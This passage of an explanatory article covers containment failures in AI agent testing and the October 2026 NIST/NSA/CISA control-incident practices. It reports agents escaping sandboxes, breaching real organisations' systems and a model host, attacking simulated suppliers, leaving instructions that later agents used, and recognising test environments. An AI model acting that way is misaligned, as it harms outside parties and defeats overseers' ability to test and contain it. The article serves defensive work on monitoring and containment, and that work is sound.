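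A simulation can also include outside parties, such as software suppliers. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could have wide permissions because they could not reach any real supplier. The main drawback is that an agent might recognize the simulation and behave differently.

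### Limits that were wrong or that failed

AISI intended its agents to have internet access, but in other tests that summer, agents reached real systems without the testers intending it. The Space Lab reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which Claude models got onto the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' production systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player searches a practice system for a hidden piece of data. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the cases to misconfigured evaluations.

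The wrong permission in these cases was network access. An exercise on practice systems needs a connection to those systems but not to any that belong to outsiders.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000 across all runs. Estimating the probability that an agent exploits a misconfiguration requires dividing the three cases by only the number of runs in which the network was misconfigured. If there were only 30 such runs, for example, the rate would be one in ten.

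In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment by exploiting several vulnerabilities, one of them previously unknown, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intended limit was narrow, but the software that enforced it had flaws.

| Tests | Network access the testers intended | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open internet | The grant covered far more than downloading |
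| Anthropic | Practice systems | The configuration also let agents reach real organizations |
| OpenAI | A restricted environment | The enforcing software had vulnerabilities |

Each fault needs a different check. A reviewer could have compared the permissions with the task and found that AISI had granted too many. A script can check for a misconfigured network by trying to contact an outside address before the test begins, and stop the test if the attempt succeeds. An unknown vulnerability is much harder to find, and the best available check is to have skilled people or models attack the boundary.

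In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In July, it published a case study in which it used advanced models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. A model used this way needs its own limits because its task is to find security gaps.

### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies were thinking particularly of agents that are not yet public and that run with reduced safeguards. The July tests fit this description well.

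The first practice is to apply least privilege to information, systems and tools, and to discard infrastructure after one use so that one agent can't leave anything behind for the next. In AISI's runs, discarding infrastructure would have protected only the test machines, because the leftover messages and accounts were on a public website.

The agencies also want a strict allowlist of network destinations and a monitored gateway for the permitted traffic, but a list of websites may be too coarse. If an agent needs to download tools from a site where anyone can publish code, allowing the site also lets the agent publish there. The testers could instead copy the tools to a server inside the testbed and remove the site from the list. If that isn't practical, the gateway has to distinguish downloading from publishing, so it must be able to read the traffic.

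Because the agencies expect agents to find misconfigurations, a single mistake should not expose a real system. If the utility's testbed depends on one firewall rule to keep an agent away from the real breaker 12, an engineer who mistypes the rule removes the only protection. If the real control system also rejects credentials from the testbed, the same error lets the agent reach the system but not operate the breaker.

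Several of the other practices test the limits themselves. Organizations should attack their controls and monitors before relying on them, and should use AI systems for this only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. They should place canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. After an incident, they should replay the recorded actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught them.

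The practices grew partly out of concerns that NIST heard at a workshop in May. Participants warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. The workshop report therefore recommends more work on containment based on the agent's authorization and on revoking credentials. Staff at the utility could end the agent's access to telemetry, messages and breakers together by disabling its key at the gateway.

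### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. According to National Law Review, the agencies also define a near-miss as an event that didn't become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

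The word "implicit" matters in a case like AISI's. The task was to solve a challenge in a simulated network, which implies that outsiders weren't part of it. But no written rule told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the network let them make contact, so if only explicit limits counted, one could argue that the agents had broken none.

The definition leaves out prompt injection because the agent is following directions from an "adversarial source". The same applies to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model. Suppose the utility's agent opens breaker 12 without approval. This is an attack if the agent was following an instruction planted in the contractor's report, but a control incident if it opened the breaker because that was the quickest way to finish its task.

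The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The distinction is useful because the two causes call for different repairs. After an injection, the utility would look for the attacker and how the text arrived. A control incident may have no attacker, so the utility would examine the model, the task and the limits instead.

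In AISI's runs, one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. This case is harder to classify because the later agents took directions from another agent, and the definition doesn't make clear whether an agent that has exceeded its own task is an "adversarial source". The event as a whole still qualifies, because nobody directed the first agent and the definition covers several agents acting in one incident.

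A test of the gateway should count harmful commands of both kinds and record those the gateway refused. The agencies recommend keeping rejected tool calls for investigations, and the utility also needs them to calculate what share of harmful attempts got through.

### From a testbed to a live system

If the gateway in the utility's testbed refuses all 500 harmful commands that a script sends it, the result supports the fairly narrow claim that the gateway refuses those kinds of commands with this policy and this information about the grid. The result is also good evidence about the live gateway if the live system has the same software, rules and connections. A failure in the testbed is usually more informative than a success, because one harmful command that gets through reveals a fault that the live system probably shares.

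Results about the gateway also carry over from a testbed better than results about the agent. A deterministic rule gives the same result whether or not the agent believes it is in a test, but the agent may behave differently if it recognizes the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. In the July runs, AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

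Even for the gateway, an average from the testbed may not apply to the control room, because the two encounter different situations in different proportions:

live failure rate = (share of situation 1 × failure rate in situation 1) + (share of situation 2 × failure rate in situation 2) + …

Suppose the gateway never fails when its readings are fresh but permits 10% of harmful commands when they are old. If 1% of the test cases have old readings, the average failure rate is 0.1%. During a storm that disrupts communications, 20% of the readings might be old, and the rate would rise to 2%. The utility should therefore report a failure rate for each situation and weight these rates by how often it observes each situation in its own control room.

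Recipients also differ, because a simulated contractor responds as programmed, while a real one may misread a notice, telephone the operator or start work early. Real people can also prevent harm that the software allowed. In AISI's runs, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI warns that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance, so the utility shouldn't count on equally careful recipients.

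Live data are less orderly than test data. Two substations may use the same name for different breakers, or the crew register may list someone who went home hours ago. A policy that works on test data can then permit a harmful command or refuse a necessary one. Replaying old control-room records through the gateway, while it is disconnected from the breakers, would reveal some of these problems before the agent starts work.

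Time pressure is hard to reproduce because testers can pause or restart a simulation. An operator whose transformer is actually overheating can't, and she may approve a request she would have questioned in a calm exercise. Tests of the answer "ask" therefore need real operators, realistic deadlines and the other alarms they would have to handle at the same time.

Stray credentials are the most likely to be missing from a testbed altogether, because engineers often build it from fresh copies of the software. A live system accumulates passwords in old scripts, shared folders and contractors' accounts. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) reports a case at CISA itself in May 2026, when administrative credentials for the agency's cloud development work turned up in a public repository under a contractor's personal account. No AI agent was involved,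 but an agent with internet access could have found the credentials as easily as a person.

The utility can put a working test password in the testbed and check whether the simulated breaker control system refuses an agent that uses it to connect directly. This tests the protection against stray credentials in general. To find actual stray passwords, the utility has to search the live system, and it should do so before connecting the agent.
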